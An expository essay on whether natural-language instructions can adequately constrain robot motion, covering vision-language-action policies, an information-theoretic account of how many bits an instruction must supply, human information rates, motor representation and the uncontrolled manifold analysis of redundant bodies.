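# Can natural language instructions adequately constrain behaviour in high-dimensional continuous action spaces?

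## Instructions, robot policies and action spaces

In language-conditioned robot control, a person tells a robot what to do in ordinary words and software turns the words into motion. The software relies on a policy, a rule that takes in the robot's current observations and an instruction and outputs motor commands. Policies are now usually trained neural networks. The instruction is a short string of symbols, while the motion is a long sequence of quantities such as joint angles, which can take any value within a range. The policy therefore has to supply a great deal that the words do not contain, as does a person following an instruction.

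The request "put the coffee next to the laptop" specifies an object, a destination and a rough kind of movement. It doesn't specify how fast the mug should move or whether it may pass over the keyboard. Most people would still carry it upright, at an ordinary pace, and leave it where nobody will knock it over.

A robot's body may have dozens of independently moving parts, each of which can follow infinitely many paths. A natural language instruction adequately constrains such a body if the resulting motion is one the speaker would accept. The instruction doesn't have to fix every joint angle, since no ordinary sentence does and hardly anyone would want one that did. Whether the motion is acceptable depends partly on the words, partly on the body, and heavily on what the policy learned in training.

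### Counting the dimensions

A degree of freedom is one independently variable quantity of a body, such as the angle of one joint. A rigid object in open space has six, three for position and three for orientation. A robot's hand needs the same six to reach any spot at any angle, so robot arms tend to have six or seven joints. The action space is the set of all commands that a controller can send to a body at one moment. It is continuous when the entries of a command are real numbers rather than choices from a fixed list.

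An arm with a simple two-jaw gripper commonly takes seven numbers per command: three to shift the hand, three to rotate it and one for the gripper. *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) uses seven-dimensional commands of this kind, from recordings of people steering a small arm by remote control. Two six-joint arms with a gripper each take 14 numbers, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio* (2026). A single five-fingered hand can have more, such as the one with 22 degrees of freedom in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026). The robot in *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) has two seven-joint arms, each with a 20-joint hand, so every command has 54 numbers even with the torso, neck and wheeled base kept still. The body of the Unitree G1 humanoid has 29 degrees of freedom, according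 to *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot climbs a ladder to change a light bulb. One of the available pairs of hands adds seven joints on each side, for a total of 43.

These counts depend on how an engineer chooses to represent the motion. *CogACT2* (2026) describes each arm by the position of its hand (three numbers), the hand's orientation (six numbers, although orientation has only three degrees of freedom) and the gripper opening (one), which makes 20 numbers for two arms. With jointed hands in place of the grippers, the same scheme needs 108. It leaves out the arms' joint angles because these differ too much from robot to robot. So a command can contain more numbers than there are degrees of freedom, or fewer when it gives only where the hand should be and other software works out the joint angles.

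The number of values a policy must produce also grows with the duration of the movement. Most current policies put out an action chunk, a short run of consecutive commands computed together. Chunks limit the build-up of small errors, make the motion smoother and let one computation serve many commands, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Li and colleagues use chunks of eight steps with seven numbers each, which makes 56 numbers. For the robot with 54 joints in use, a chunk of 24 steps has 1,296 numbers, and the robot executes only the first 16 steps, about half a second of movement. Carrying a mug across a desk might take five seconds. At 50 commands per second, a pair of six-joint arms with grippers would receive 3,500 numbers in that time, while the sentence about the coffee has seven words.

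The raw count overstates the freedom. Successive commands are nearly alike because a hand cannot jump from one place to another. Dividing each number's range into 256 steps gives a 56-number chunk 2^448 possible values, roughly 10^135, but almost all of them are tremors that nobody would recognise as actions.

### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

The standard policy for following instructions is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which engineers build on an existing model of images and text. *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traces the development of VLAs through RT-1 (2022), which learned from 130,000 demonstrations, and RT-2 (2023), which added knowledge from web images and text. The open-source policies Octo and OpenVLA followed in 2024.

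*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a policy with an unusually large language component. A vision encoder turns the camera images into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), the words of the instruction become vectors too, and the backbone, a network of 552 billion parameters, processes them together. It outputs another series of vectors, each containing 5,120 numbers, which carry what it has extracted from the scene and the request. The half of the backbone that would generate text never runs.

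A second, smaller network, the action head, generates the robot's commands from the backbone's vectors and a reading of the robot's own state. It starts with a chunk of 16 commands made of random noise and refines it into a usable sequence in four steps. The robot executes the first eight commands, the cameras deliver new images, and the cycle repeats. In a simulated kitchen, the computation took a median of 216 milliseconds per chunk.

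The refining rests on a method with the name flow matching. In training, one takes a demonstrated chunk A and some noise ε of the same shape and mixes them:

A^τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

Here τ runs from 0, which is all noise, to 1, which is the demonstration. The straight line from the noise to the demonstration has the direction A − ε, and the action head learns to predict this direction from the mixture, the value of τ, the backbone's vectors and the robot's state. In use there is no demonstration, so the action head starts from noise and relies on its estimate of A − ε. It adds a quarter of this estimate to the noise, estimates again from the new position, and after four such steps has a chunk.

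Starting from noise may look perverse, but it solves a real problem. Suppose half the demonstrators carried the mug round the left side of the laptop and half round the right. A network that must output one best guess, with squared error as the penalty, would learn the average of the two, a path straight through the screen. A flow-matching head also sets off towards the average. As the chunk takes shape, though, it comes to resemble one route more than the other, and the later corrections take it the rest of the way there. Which route wins depends on the noise. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, accordingly write a policy as

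a = π(o, ℓ; ξ)

where a is the action or chunk, o the observation, ℓ the instruction and ξ a random seed. The same picture and the same sentence can send the mug left on one run and right on the next.

The other way to produce motion is to treat it as a kind of text. Developers divide the range of each number into bins, often 256, assign each bin a symbol, or token, and train the model to predict the next action token just as it predicts the next word. With 256 bins, a range of 10 centimetres has steps of about 0.4 millimetres. An eight-step arm chunk takes 56 tokens, which the model usually produces one after another. Newer tokenizers, the programs that convert motion into tokens, compress the chunk first. FAST, for example, breaks each dimension into slow and fast components and rounds most of the fast ones to zero. Several recent systems train the backbone on tokens but use a continuous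 head to produce the actual motion, an approach that *Physical AI* describes as a common direction. Li and colleagues found that when a tokenizer compresses a motion, it can lose the part that distinguishes one verb from another.

Neither design checks the finished chunk against the instruction. The instruction is one of several inputs, and how much it influences the motion depends on training. In some policies it has little effect.

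A controller must also turn each chunk into movement. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a simple controller takes the VLA's output and drives each joint towards its target. If the output gives hand positions instead of joint angles, inverse kinematics first calculates joint angles that put the hand there. Humanoids also need a controller to keep their balance. In *CLIFT* (2026), the policy sets joint angles for the arms and hands but gives the lower body only a speed and a heading, and a separately trained controller keeps the robot on its feet. *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement by the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a system in which the part that processes language does not plan footsteps. The policy sets targets for every joint from legs to fingers 200 times a second, and a lower-level network handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

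A rival to these approaches emerged in autumn 2026. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tests a general-purpose model that issues robot commands itself, without retraining, after studying demonstrations as reference material. The model matched or beat the best published result on most of the 12 benchmarks. It did better when it commanded the hand's position than when it specified joint angles, which is consistent with the idea that such a model reasons more easily about positions in space. It also did well as a supervisor that reviews and corrects a VLA's action chunk before the robot carries it out. This arrangement includes the missing comparison between motion and request, but it is slow and costly.

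### Learning from demonstrations

VLAs learn most of their motor skills by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, a computer records the images, joint readings and commands, and an annotator labels the recording with a sentence. Training then adjusts the network to make the demonstrated commands more probable given the observations and the sentence.

Park and colleagues point out that each recording in the standard datasets has only one sentence, which the training procedure attaches to every moment of the recording. A five-second coffee demonstration at 50 commands per second would thus pair the same seven words with 250 different commands, through the reach, the grasp, the carrying and the release. They suspect that the network therefore learns to use the words mainly as a label for the task, and takes the details of the movement from the images, which change throughout. This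 is plausible, because a constant label cannot explain why the hand closes at one moment and opens later, and they test it by rewriting the sentences.

The training objective rewards the policy for matching the demonstrators' actions. It has no term for whether the policy carried out the instruction or whether anyone would object to how it did so. If the demonstrators always kept the mug level, the policy will tend to keep it level, even if no instruction in the data mentions tilt. If some of them were careless, the policy learns their habits too, paired with the same instructions. A few demonstrators can set the pattern, since Yu and colleagues needed only ten demonstrations per task to reach 87.8 percent success on one simulated suite.

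Ai and colleagues note that even a narrow instruction such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. This mattered to them because they wanted to train on both good and bad recordings, including failures. They argue that with bare task descriptions, the network would blend the different ways of doing a task into something worse than the best of them. So they also labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. At run time they ask the policy for speed, top quality and no mistakes. A version without these labels did worse on every task in the comparison.

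### What the coffee sentence leaves open

"Put the coffee next to the laptop" is a task instruction: its words give a result to achieve. It includes no manner instruction, such as "slowly" or "by the handle". For a mug, a desk and a seven-joint arm, that leaves at least these matters open:

- The path. The mug can go round the laptop or directly over the keys.
- The tilt. A half-empty mug tolerates a lean that would empty a full one.
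- The speed. The trip can take two seconds or twenty, and a sharp start or stop makes the coffee slosh.
- The grip force. Stoneware survives almost any squeeze, whereas a paper cup buckles under a firm one and slips out of a weak one.
- The elbow position. The hand can trace exactly the same path with the elbow high or low, and a low elbow may sweep a phone off the desk.
- The distance from the keyboard. Two centimetres is next to the laptop, and so is fifteen.

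The robot must still settle all six. Path, tilt and speed come mostly from the demonstrations, and the noise determines the choice where the demonstrators differed. The policy's command often doesn't include grip force. Many grippers accept only an opening width, so the force depends on how much narrower that width is than the mug and how stiffly the motor drives toward it. If the policy commands the position of the hand, the inverse kinematics determines where the elbow goes, using a rule that wasn't written for this task. The instruction directly constrains only the last item, because "next to" rules out the far end of the desk. Within the area that remains, the placement again comes from the demonstrations.

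Some of these choices are harmless, such as holding the elbow five centimetres higher in a clear space. But a full mug tilted thirty degrees above a keyboard could spill onto it, and nothing in the seven-word instruction distinguishes the two cases.

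## What it means for words to constrain an action

Two sets of motions make the question about the coffee precise. The satisfaction set, S, contains every motion that literally carries out the instruction. For "put the coffee next to the laptop", S includes carrying the cup upright round the back of the screen and carrying it tilted over the keyboard, so long as the coffee ends up next to the laptop. The acceptable set, G, contains every motion the person giving the instruction would accept. G varies with the person and the scene, since somebody with a waterproof keyboard may not mind the short route over it.

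A motion here means the whole movement, because instructions differ in which part of it they describe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes instructions that specify actions, goal states or policies, and gives "avoid the scorpion" as an example of a constraint on a policy. That instruction applies at every moment of the movement, whereas the coffee sentence concerns only where things end up. Both kinds of instruction have a satisfaction set if the set's members are whole movements.

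S and G usually overlap without either containing the other. The tilted carry is in S but outside G. If papers cover the desk and the robot leaves the mug on the windowsill, it hasn't literally followed the instruction, but the speaker may be content, so this motion is in G but outside S.

### Two standards of adequacy

By a strict standard, an instruction is adequate when every motion in S is also in G (S ⊆ G). It then doesn't matter how the robot chooses among the motions that carry out the words. Few everyday instructions come close to meeting this standard. Adding "keep it upright" rules out spilling the coffee by tilting it, but the robot could still move fast enough to throw coffee over the rim, or knock over a vase on the way.

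However, an instruction can meet the strict standard simply by adding "in a way I would accept", because S then lies inside G by definition. A robot that knew nothing about keyboards would learn nothing about them from that phrase. So the strict standard isn't enough by itself, and the policy also has to recognise which motions fit the words.

The practical standard brings the policy in. An instruction is adequate for a given policy if the policy, told the sentence, produces an acceptable motion with high enough probability:

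P(a ∈ G | o, ℓ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here a is the whole motion, o the scene, ℓ the instruction, and ε the failure rate that the speaker tolerates. The probability reflects the policy's random seed and whatever is unpredictable in the world, such as how slippery the mug is. How small ε should be depends on how much harm a failure does. A robot that moves 50 mugs a day with ε at 0.01 will produce an unacceptable motion about every other day. That is a minor nuisance if the mug ends up slightly out of reach, but a serious problem if a spill ruins a laptop each time, so a sensible speaker would want a much smaller ε for spills than for awkward placements.

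Neither standard implies the other. A robot that ignores speech will fail the practical standard even if the request is worded carefully enough to meet the strict one. A robot with good default behaviour can meet the practical standard when given a sentence that falls far short of the strict one, and most successful instructions between people work this way. The practical standard therefore applies to a sentence and a policy together, so the seven words about the coffee may be adequate for one policy and inadequate for another in the same kitchen.

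### Ambiguity, vagueness, underspecification and disobedience

Suppose the kitchen counter has a mug of coffee and a bag of ground coffee on it. The sentence is then ambiguous because "the coffee" could mean either. It has two candidate satisfaction sets, and the speaker has one of them in mind. A listener can resolve the ambiguity by asking, or by knowing that people drink coffee at laptops and rarely want a bag of grounds there. Luketina and colleagues argue more generally that using natural language takes common sense, knowledge of the world and context.

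"Next to" is vague, so the sentence has one satisfaction set with no sharp boundary. Fifteen centimetres from the laptop clearly counts and two metres clearly doesn't, but 50 centimetres is borderline. Asking the speaker may not reveal a cut-off, because the speaker may never have had one in mind.

An instruction can still be underspecified when everybody agrees on what it means. Suppose the right mug ends up fifteen centimetres from the laptop, but it was tilted at thirty degrees as it passed over the keyboard. The instruction did not exclude this motion, so S contains motions outside G. An instruction is also underspecified if it leaves open something the task needs settled, such as which side of the laptop the mug should stand on when a left-handed person is about to reach for it.

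A robot plainly disobeys when the words are clear enough and it is able to comply, but it puts the mug beside the phone. Its motion is then outside S. If the robot heads for the right spot but drops the mug on the way, its motion is also outside S, but the robot is clumsy rather than disobedient.

A spill on a keyboard can have several of these causes. If the speaker said only the original seven words, the spill came from underspecification (or clumsiness). If the speaker had added "keep it upright" and the robot tilted the mug anyway, it disobeyed, and more words probably wouldn't help. Observers often can't identify the cause from a single run, so they have to change the words and see whether the motion changes with them.

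Ambiguity and vagueness also cause no problem when every reading of the instruction leads into G. If the speaker would be happy with the mug anywhere on that half of the desk, it doesn't matter whether 50 centimetres away counts as "next to".

### The counting argument

A natural argument says that words can't possibly constrain a body with many continuous dimensions. It runs like this:

1. A robot can make an enormous number of different motions. With 256 levels for each number, a single 56-number chunk has 2^448 possible values.
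2. There are far fewer sentences. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^28 strings of seven words, or about 2^93, and nearly all of them are nonsense.
3. A sentence constrains motion only if it singles out one motion from the rest.
4. Therefore sentences leave nearly all motion unconstrained.

At 50 commands per second, a chunk of eight commands lasts 0.16 seconds. Even if every seven-word string named a different chunk, only one possible chunk in 2^355 would have a name. Naming every chunk would take strings of 34 words.

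A sentence can adequately constrain a robot's behaviour without singling out one motion. A short description can pick out an infinite set, as "even number" does. The eight words "Keep the mug within ten degrees of upright" allow infinitely many motions and exclude infinitely many others. Adequacy depends only on whether the robot's motion belongs to G, which may be huge.

The premise is nearly true in some cases. A choreographer may have an exact movement in mind and reject any visible departure from it, so that G shrinks almost to a point, and choreographers do rely heavily on showing. More generally, the counting argument applies to the number of different things a speaker might want. If there are 1,000 equally likely requests whose acceptable sets don't overlap, the listener needs about 10 bits to tell them apart, because 2^10 is 1,024. The number of joints in the listener's body matters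 only if people want more different things when there are more joints.

### The price in bits

Information theory offers a more careful version, which weighs motions by how likely they are instead of counting them. Let P be the policy's prior, the distribution of motions it would produce in a scene before taking the instruction into account. P(G) is the share of this distribution that is already acceptable. An instruction that moves all the probability into G must supply at least

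−log₂ P(G)

bits. Each bit halves the range of possibilities, so if one motion in eight is acceptable to begin with, the price is three bits.

To see why, let Q be the distribution of motions after the instruction, with all its probability inside G. The standard measure of the information it takes to get from P to Q is the relative entropy,

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(a) log₂ [Q(a) / P(a)]

Inside G, the prior probability of a motion is P(G) times its probability given that the motion is acceptable, P(a | G). Substituting this gives

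D(Q‖P) = −log₂ P(G) + D(Q‖P(· | G))

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when the policy keeps the same relative probabilities among the acceptable motions, so the minimum is −log₂ P(G). Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, apply the same kind of calculation to kittens that grew up among vertical stripes. Ordinary surroundings contain edges at all angles across 180 degrees, but the kittens saw only a 40-degree range. Learning the new range therefore took log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, even though it reorganised wiring in the visual cortex.

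If the prior is uniform, with all 256 levels of every number equally likely, specifying the 56-number chunk exactly takes 8 bits per number, or 448 bits. If each number only has to fall in a given quarter of its range, it takes 2 bits per number, or 112 bits. If only six of the numbers have to meet that requirement, 12 bits are enough. If the prior is instead a trained policy that would do something acceptable once in 1,000 tries without any instruction, getting an acceptable action takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

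The example also shows that continuity contributes very little. Naming the exact chunk takes 896 bits if each number has 65,536 levels instead of 256, and infinitely many bits if the numbers are real. Putting every number in the right quarter of its range takes 112 bits in all three cases.

High dimensionality is a more serious problem. A chunk for the robot with 54 joints in use contains 1,296 numbers, and restricting each to a given quarter of its range would take 2,592 bits. If every dimension matters and the prior doesn't help, the number of bits needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and the pessimistic view is right. Real cases need fewer bits to the extent that redundancy makes many dimensions irrelevant and learned movement already stays within a few well-behaved patterns.

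An instruction carrying only a few bits of information can select a very elaborate movement if the policy learned the details of that movement in training. Suppose one request in 16 is "wave", and the policy always responds with the same complicated wave. The policy's prior, which is its distribution over movements averaged over requests, then gives that wave a probability of at least 1/16, so selecting it takes at most 4 bits.

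### How the words and the policy share the cost

For the coffee, imagine a robot in front of ten objects and ten places to put them, equally likely to move any object to any place. Assume too that only one in ten of its ways of carrying the mug is acceptable. The prior probability of an acceptable motion is then 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 1,000. As long as every acceptable motion also carries out the words, the price splits into two parts:

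−log₂ P(G) = −log₂ P(S) − log₂ P(G | S)

The sentence names the object and the place, which supplies the 6.6 bits in the P(S) term. The other 3.3 bits concern how to carry the mug, which the sentence doesn't specify. A robot that follows the instruction but otherwise acts as it would have without it will act acceptably one time in ten.

Now give the same sentence to a robot that learned from careful demonstrators, so that 99 in 100 of its ways of carrying a mug are acceptable. The missing part shrinks from 3.3 bits to about 0.015, and the instruction meets the practical standard with ε at 0.01. For a policy that obeys and otherwise keeps its habits, the practical standard amounts to

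P(G | S) ≥ 1 − ε

This condition is not a reliable guide when a policy searches S for the highest-scoring motion, because the search may select motions that were very rare under the prior.

If the speaker accepts a 5 percent failure rate, the minimum for the one-in-1,000 prior falls slightly, from about 10 bits to 9.2.

A manner instruction such as "keep it upright" can pay for some of what the task instruction leaves out. Park and colleagues express this as an inequality:

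I(A*; L_how | O, L_what) > 0

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity provides about another, and A* is an action that accomplishes the task. The inequality means that, given the scene O and the task L_what, an accurate manner instruction L_how still provides information about which action will work. That seems right whenever several actions remain possible and some of them would fail. The inequality doesn't specify how much information the instruction provides, which could be 3.3 bits for the careless robot and is almost none for the careful one. Even when the information is available, a policy may not use it.

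### How many bits people can supply

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, measured how much information speech carries per second. They recorded 170 people reading 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages, with similar meanings across languages, and counted syllables per second, excluding longer pauses. From separate written collections, they estimated how unpredictable a syllable is given the preceding syllable of the same word. This ranged from 4.8 bits per syllable for Basque to 8.0 for Vietnamese. Languages with less information per syllable were spoken faster, and the product of the two quantities averaged 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

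This figure is too high, because a listener can also predict a great deal from the rest of the sentence. Zheng and Meister use the classic estimate that English text carries about one bit per character once a reader uses all its regularities. At a comfortable narration speed of 160 words per minute, with five characters per word, English speech carries only about 13 bits per second.

| Requirement on the 56-number chunk | Bits | Time at 39 bits/s | Time at 13 bits/s |
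| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One exact chunk at 256 levels | 448 | 11.5 s | 34 s |
| Every number in a given quarter of its range | 112 | 2.9 s | 8.6 s |
| Six numbers in a given quarter | 12 | 0.3 s | 0.9 s |
| Any acceptable motion, if the prior finds one in 1,000 tries | 10 | 0.3 s | 0.8 s |

Nobody could dictate exact chunks to a robot that executes each one in a fraction of a second, but a person can select a kind of action with about a second of speech. "Put the coffee next to the laptop" has nine syllables, which carry 43 to 72 bits at 4.8 to 8.0 bits per syllable, or about 35 bits at one bit per character. On any of these estimates, the sentence carries too few bits to place each of the 56 numbers in the correct quarter of its range, but more than enough for the two jobs that need fewer bits.

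These times are best cases because they assume that every bit of speech helps specify the motion. "Set the mug down beside the computer" has almost the same satisfaction set as the original instruction, so the bits that distinguish the two wordings add almost nothing about what the robot should do.

Human action seems to have a similarly low information rate. Zheng and Meister reviewed measurements from nearly a century of research and found a typical rate of about 10 bits per second. A typist at 120 words per minute produces ten characters a second, or 10 bits at about one bit per character. People moving a hand rapidly between targets in laboratory tasks reach 10 to 12 bits per second. A champion who inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded took in 11.8 bits per second during the inspection. Other tasks vary more, from 5 for memorising binary digits to up to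 45 for reading, but every rate in the survey is far below the billion bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for the senses.

Zheng and Meister count only the differences between movements that matter to a given task. Without a task, the entropy of any behaviour would grow without limit as it was measured more finely, since a person can scratch a toe in endlessly many ways that differ by a micron. In their count, pressing two different keys is two actions, while pressing the same key for 91 or 92 milliseconds is one. A task in their sense therefore plays the same role as the acceptable set, because it groups together all the movements whose differences nobody cares about.

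Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains how a slow stream of choices can govern rich movement. A skilled Rubik's cube solver decides which face to turn next a few times a second. Each turn requires finger placement, a stable grip, coordinated muscles and constant correction by touch, but practised motor programs, the spinal cord and the mechanics of the cube handle these. Jiang sees the same pattern in language, where a few words can be enough because the speakers already share a history, a situation and an object of attention.

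Zheng and Meister conclude that paralysed people could control a powered exoskeleton with short voice commands (their example is "Siri: sip beer") instead of having each movement decoded from electrodes in the brain, provided that the machine predicts what its user is likely to want. In the bits formula, this prediction raises P(G) enough for two or three words to supply the remaining bits.

### Objections to the figure of 10 bits

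Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them, he said, would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the case for conscious tasks convincing. The objection is fairly mild for instructions, which usually leave balance to the person following them. But something still has to supply that information, and a robot without a balance controller can't get it from the instruction.

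The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. Success at typing and card memory is defined regardless of how the person performs them, and Zheng and Meister acknowledge that an information rate for dancing would be hard to define. Roos and Oulasvirta (2011), in *An Extended Framework for Measuring the Information Capacity*, had already tried to define one. They treat a movement as controlled to the extent that the person can repeat it. Their method predicts each joint angle from its own last two values, then adds the matching moment of a repeat performance to the prediction and measures the improvement in bits. Constant motion and random flailing both score low, the first because it is predictable without the repeat and the second because nobody can repeat it.

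Roos and Oulasvirta applied the method to 20 recordings of modern dance. The best pair of matching sequences gave 103 bits per second, and the next best pairs gave 36 and 29. They say the top value is very likely too high, because they added up the joints separately and so counted shared information several times. The same two recordings with their roles swapped gave only 14 bits per second, which is another reason to treat the top value with caution. Still, the idea behind the measurement is sound. An instruction adequate for delivering coffee would not be adequate for teaching a dance solo, because when the way of moving is the goal, far more differences count, G is much narrower, and the relevant rate may be well above 10 bits per second.

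### Propositions and movements

The bits formula assumes that any words can be matched with any motion, but the two may differ in form in a way that prevents this. Words express propositions, which are true or false and can serve as premises in reasoning, and a movement of the wrist doesn't look like something a proposition could capture.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, develop the point for a single human agent. They distinguish the content of a representation from its format. A line on a city map and a list of written directions can describe the same route to the station, so they have the same content in different formats. Format also limits content, since no map can show that a mountain with an inaccessible summit is impossible. On their account, intentions have a propositional format, while motor representations, the states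 that prepare and guide a movement, have a distinct format.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that some motor representations are about outcomes such as grasping, just as intentions are, and not only about muscles and joint angles. Their evidence comes from experiments that vary the movement and the outcome separately. Some markers of motor processing stay the same whether a subject grasps with ordinary pliers, which requires closing the hand, or with reversed pliers, which requires opening it. Some change when the same grasping movement leads to eating rather than to putting the object down.

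The evidence that motor representations have a separate format comes from studies of imagined action. Imagining moving an object takes about as long as moving it, and turning a cup's handle to an awkward angle makes both real and imagined grasps more effortful. Reasoning with sentences shows no such pattern. Butterfill and Sinigaglia conclude that motor representations can't serve as premises or conclusions in practical reasoning, and that no single planning process combines them with intentions.

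If that is right, a person who reaches for a mug has two states that both specify an outcome but can't be combined in reasoning. The two normally agree, and not by accident. Butterfill and Sinigaglia call explaining this agreement the interface problem. In *Twin Interface Problems*, Butterfill counts two sets of outcomes as matching when bringing about one would normally cause or constitute the other, at least in part, so the two states can agree without having identical contents. Closing the fingers round the handle, for example, matches having coffee by the laptop. Butterfill offers format only tentatively as the reason the two states don't combine in reasoning, and the problem remains whether or not that explanation is correct.

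The problem carries over to instructions, because a listener who agrees to a request forms an intention with much the same content as the sentence. Some differences between movements can't be expressed in any sentence, but such a difference is harmless when both movements are acceptable. Inferring from these differences that words can't constrain movement would therefore repeat the mistake in the counting argument. The differences cause trouble only if they separate movements in G from those outside it, as they may in a violinist's bowing or a surgeon's touch.

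For such cases, Butterfill and Sinigaglia propose that an intention can refer to an outcome by deferring to a motor representation of it. A demonstrative is the natural way to do this, as in "I'll do it like this". "Like this" can pick out quite an exact movement without describing it, just as "paint the wall this colour" can pick out an exact colour without describing it. The intention stays propositional, and the motor representation fixes part of what the intention is about.

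Critics reply that the proposal assumes what it should explain, because "this" can refer to the right motor representation only if something already connects the intention with that representation rather than another. Some of them instead explain the connection by a causal process that preserves content from intention to movement. On this view, a person who has learned to do a cartwheel has a concept of it that can set off a general motor pattern, and the details get filled in afterwards. Others doubt that the gap between intentions and motor representations is so wide, and think that intentions built from such concepts are already partly in a motor format.

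The objection to demonstratives is strong if they are supposed to explain how intention and movement connect at all. It is weaker against their use between people, because the speaker can point at a visible movement and the listener can usually see which one is meant. The phrase "like this" can be short because the movement supplies nearly all the information. But the phrase is useless to a robot unless it can watch the movement and tell which features matter, such as keeping the mug level, and which don't, such as using the left hand.

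## Redundancy: when the unspecified dimensions do not matter

A body is redundant for a task when it has more degrees of freedom than the task fixes, so that many motions give the same result. Redundancy is the best reason to think that a short sentence can be enough for a complicated body. An instruction needs no extra bits for dimensions that don't affect whether a motion is acceptable, such as the height of the elbow in a clear space.

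### Bernstein's problem

From the 1920s, the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein recorded the movements of hundreds of workers, musicians, athletes and children. As Prilutsky and Zatsiorsky recount in *Neural Control Principles*, he counted seven degrees of freedom between the shoulder blade and the wrist in his 1947 book, and 16 between the chest and a fingertip. Later researchers counted 244 in the whole body, as well as more than 640 separately acting parts of muscles. Of the 244, 147 joints supply 238, and the other six are presumably the body's overall position and orientation. So the path of a hand doesn't determine the joint angles, and the joint angles don't determine the muscle forces. Bernstein wrote that the main problem of coordination lies in "overcoming the redundant degrees of freedom of a moving organ".

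Many researchers took this to mean that the nervous system must remove the surplus, and looked for a quantity, such as effort, that it might minimise to reach a single solution. Latash, in *The bliss (not the problem) of motor abundance (not redundancy)* (2012), replies that this was the wrong problem. He prefers to call the extra degrees of freedom abundance, because they let a person deal with a second task or an unexpected disturbance without spoiling the first task, as when somebody carrying a full cup presses a light switch with an elbow.

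Bernstein may not have held the view that Latash rejects. *How might humans learn to use muscles?*, a review of theories of motor control, quotes a 1957 passage in which he calls eliminating degrees of freedom a primitive method that people use when they start learning a skill and later replace with a more flexible one.

The same review attributes redundancy to the way people describe tasks. If only the fingertip's movement mattered, someone standing at a keyboard could reach the next key by using almost any joint from the knuckles to the feet. Typists mostly use their fingers because they also want to be fast and accurate. Similarly, a child told to "make a muscle" takes up the same posture as one told to "hold your forearm vertical", but also tenses the biceps and triceps against each other. The second child's instruction leaves open the muscle activity that "make a muscle" specifies.

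Tasks also have unstated requirements, such as avoiding fatigue or being ready for a bump, and these further reduce the freedom. The arm may not even have many spare muscles, according to the review. Most models treat the finger joints and the spine as rigid, but when those joints are included, the number of muscles is close to the minimum of two per degree of freedom, one to pull in each direction.

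### Finding the dimensions that matter

Researchers can test which dimensions a person controls only loosely by recording the same movement many times and analysing how it varies. The usual technique is uncontrolled manifold analysis.

The arm moves in a vertical plane and has three links, each of length L. Let φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ be the directions in which the links point, measured anticlockwise from the right. With the base at (0, 0), the tip is at

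x = L(cos φ₁ + cos φ₂ + cos φ₃)

y = L(sin φ₁ + sin φ₂ + sin φ₃)

There are three angles and two coordinates, so fixing the tip's position leaves one dimension free. The combinations of angles that put the tip in a given place form the uncontrolled manifold for that place. A controller that only has to regulate the tip can ignore movement within this manifold.

Suppose the first link points right, the second up and the third left, so that they form three sides of a square and the tip is at (0, L). The Jacobian is the table of how quickly each result changes with each angle. In this posture it is

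| | per radian of φ₁ | per radian of φ₂ | per radian of φ₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in x | 0 | −L | 0 |
| Change in y | L | 0 | −L |

The null space of the Jacobian contains the small changes of angle that leave both results unchanged. Here the second link must keep its direction, and the first and third must turn equally in the same direction. If the links are 50 centimetres long, turning the first and third by three degrees in the same direction leaves the tip where it is, while turning them by three degrees in opposite directions moves it about five centimetres.

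Mangalam and Stergiou (2026), in *Same geometry, different dynamics*, set out the standard calculation. For each repetition i, one takes the deviation Δθᵢ from the average posture and splits it into a part inside the null space and a part at right angles to it. The two variances over N repetitions are

V_UCM = Σ ‖part of Δθᵢ inside‖² / (N × dimensions inside)

V_ORT = Σ ‖part of Δθᵢ outside‖² / (N × dimensions outside)

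Dividing each variance by the number of dimensions in its space makes the comparison fair, since the larger space would otherwise tend to contain more variance. If V_UCM is greater than V_ORT, there is more variance per dimension in the directions that do not affect the task than in those that do.

For the three-link arm, suppose each link's direction varies with a standard deviation of three degrees. If the links vary independently, V_UCM and V_ORT are both 9 and their ratio is 1. If the first and third links tend to deviate in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.8, V_UCM rises to 16.2, V_ORT falls to 5.4 and the ratio rises to 3, so the tip varies less even though each link varies as much as before.

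*Identifying the control structure of multijoint coordination during pistol shooting* (2000) applied the method to people aiming a laser pistol at a target under four conditions. Markers on the arm tracked seven joint angles. The barrel's direction has only two dimensions (up or down, left or right), so the arm's posture can vary in five dimensions without changing where the pistol points.

The study tested several candidates for the quantity that the shooters were keeping steady. The direction of the barrel relative to the target separated the two kinds of variance best. Joint fluctuations that would have turned the barrel away from the target were much smaller than those that wouldn't, both throughout the movement and at the moment of firing. The gun's position in space and the arm's centre of mass also seemed to be steady early and midway through the movement, but not at the shot. The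 geometry of the task didn't force this result, because a shooter could also hit the target by holding every joint equally still. The shooters were precise about the barrel's direction, which decides whether they hit, and fairly loose about the rest, and a short task instruction relies on people doing this.

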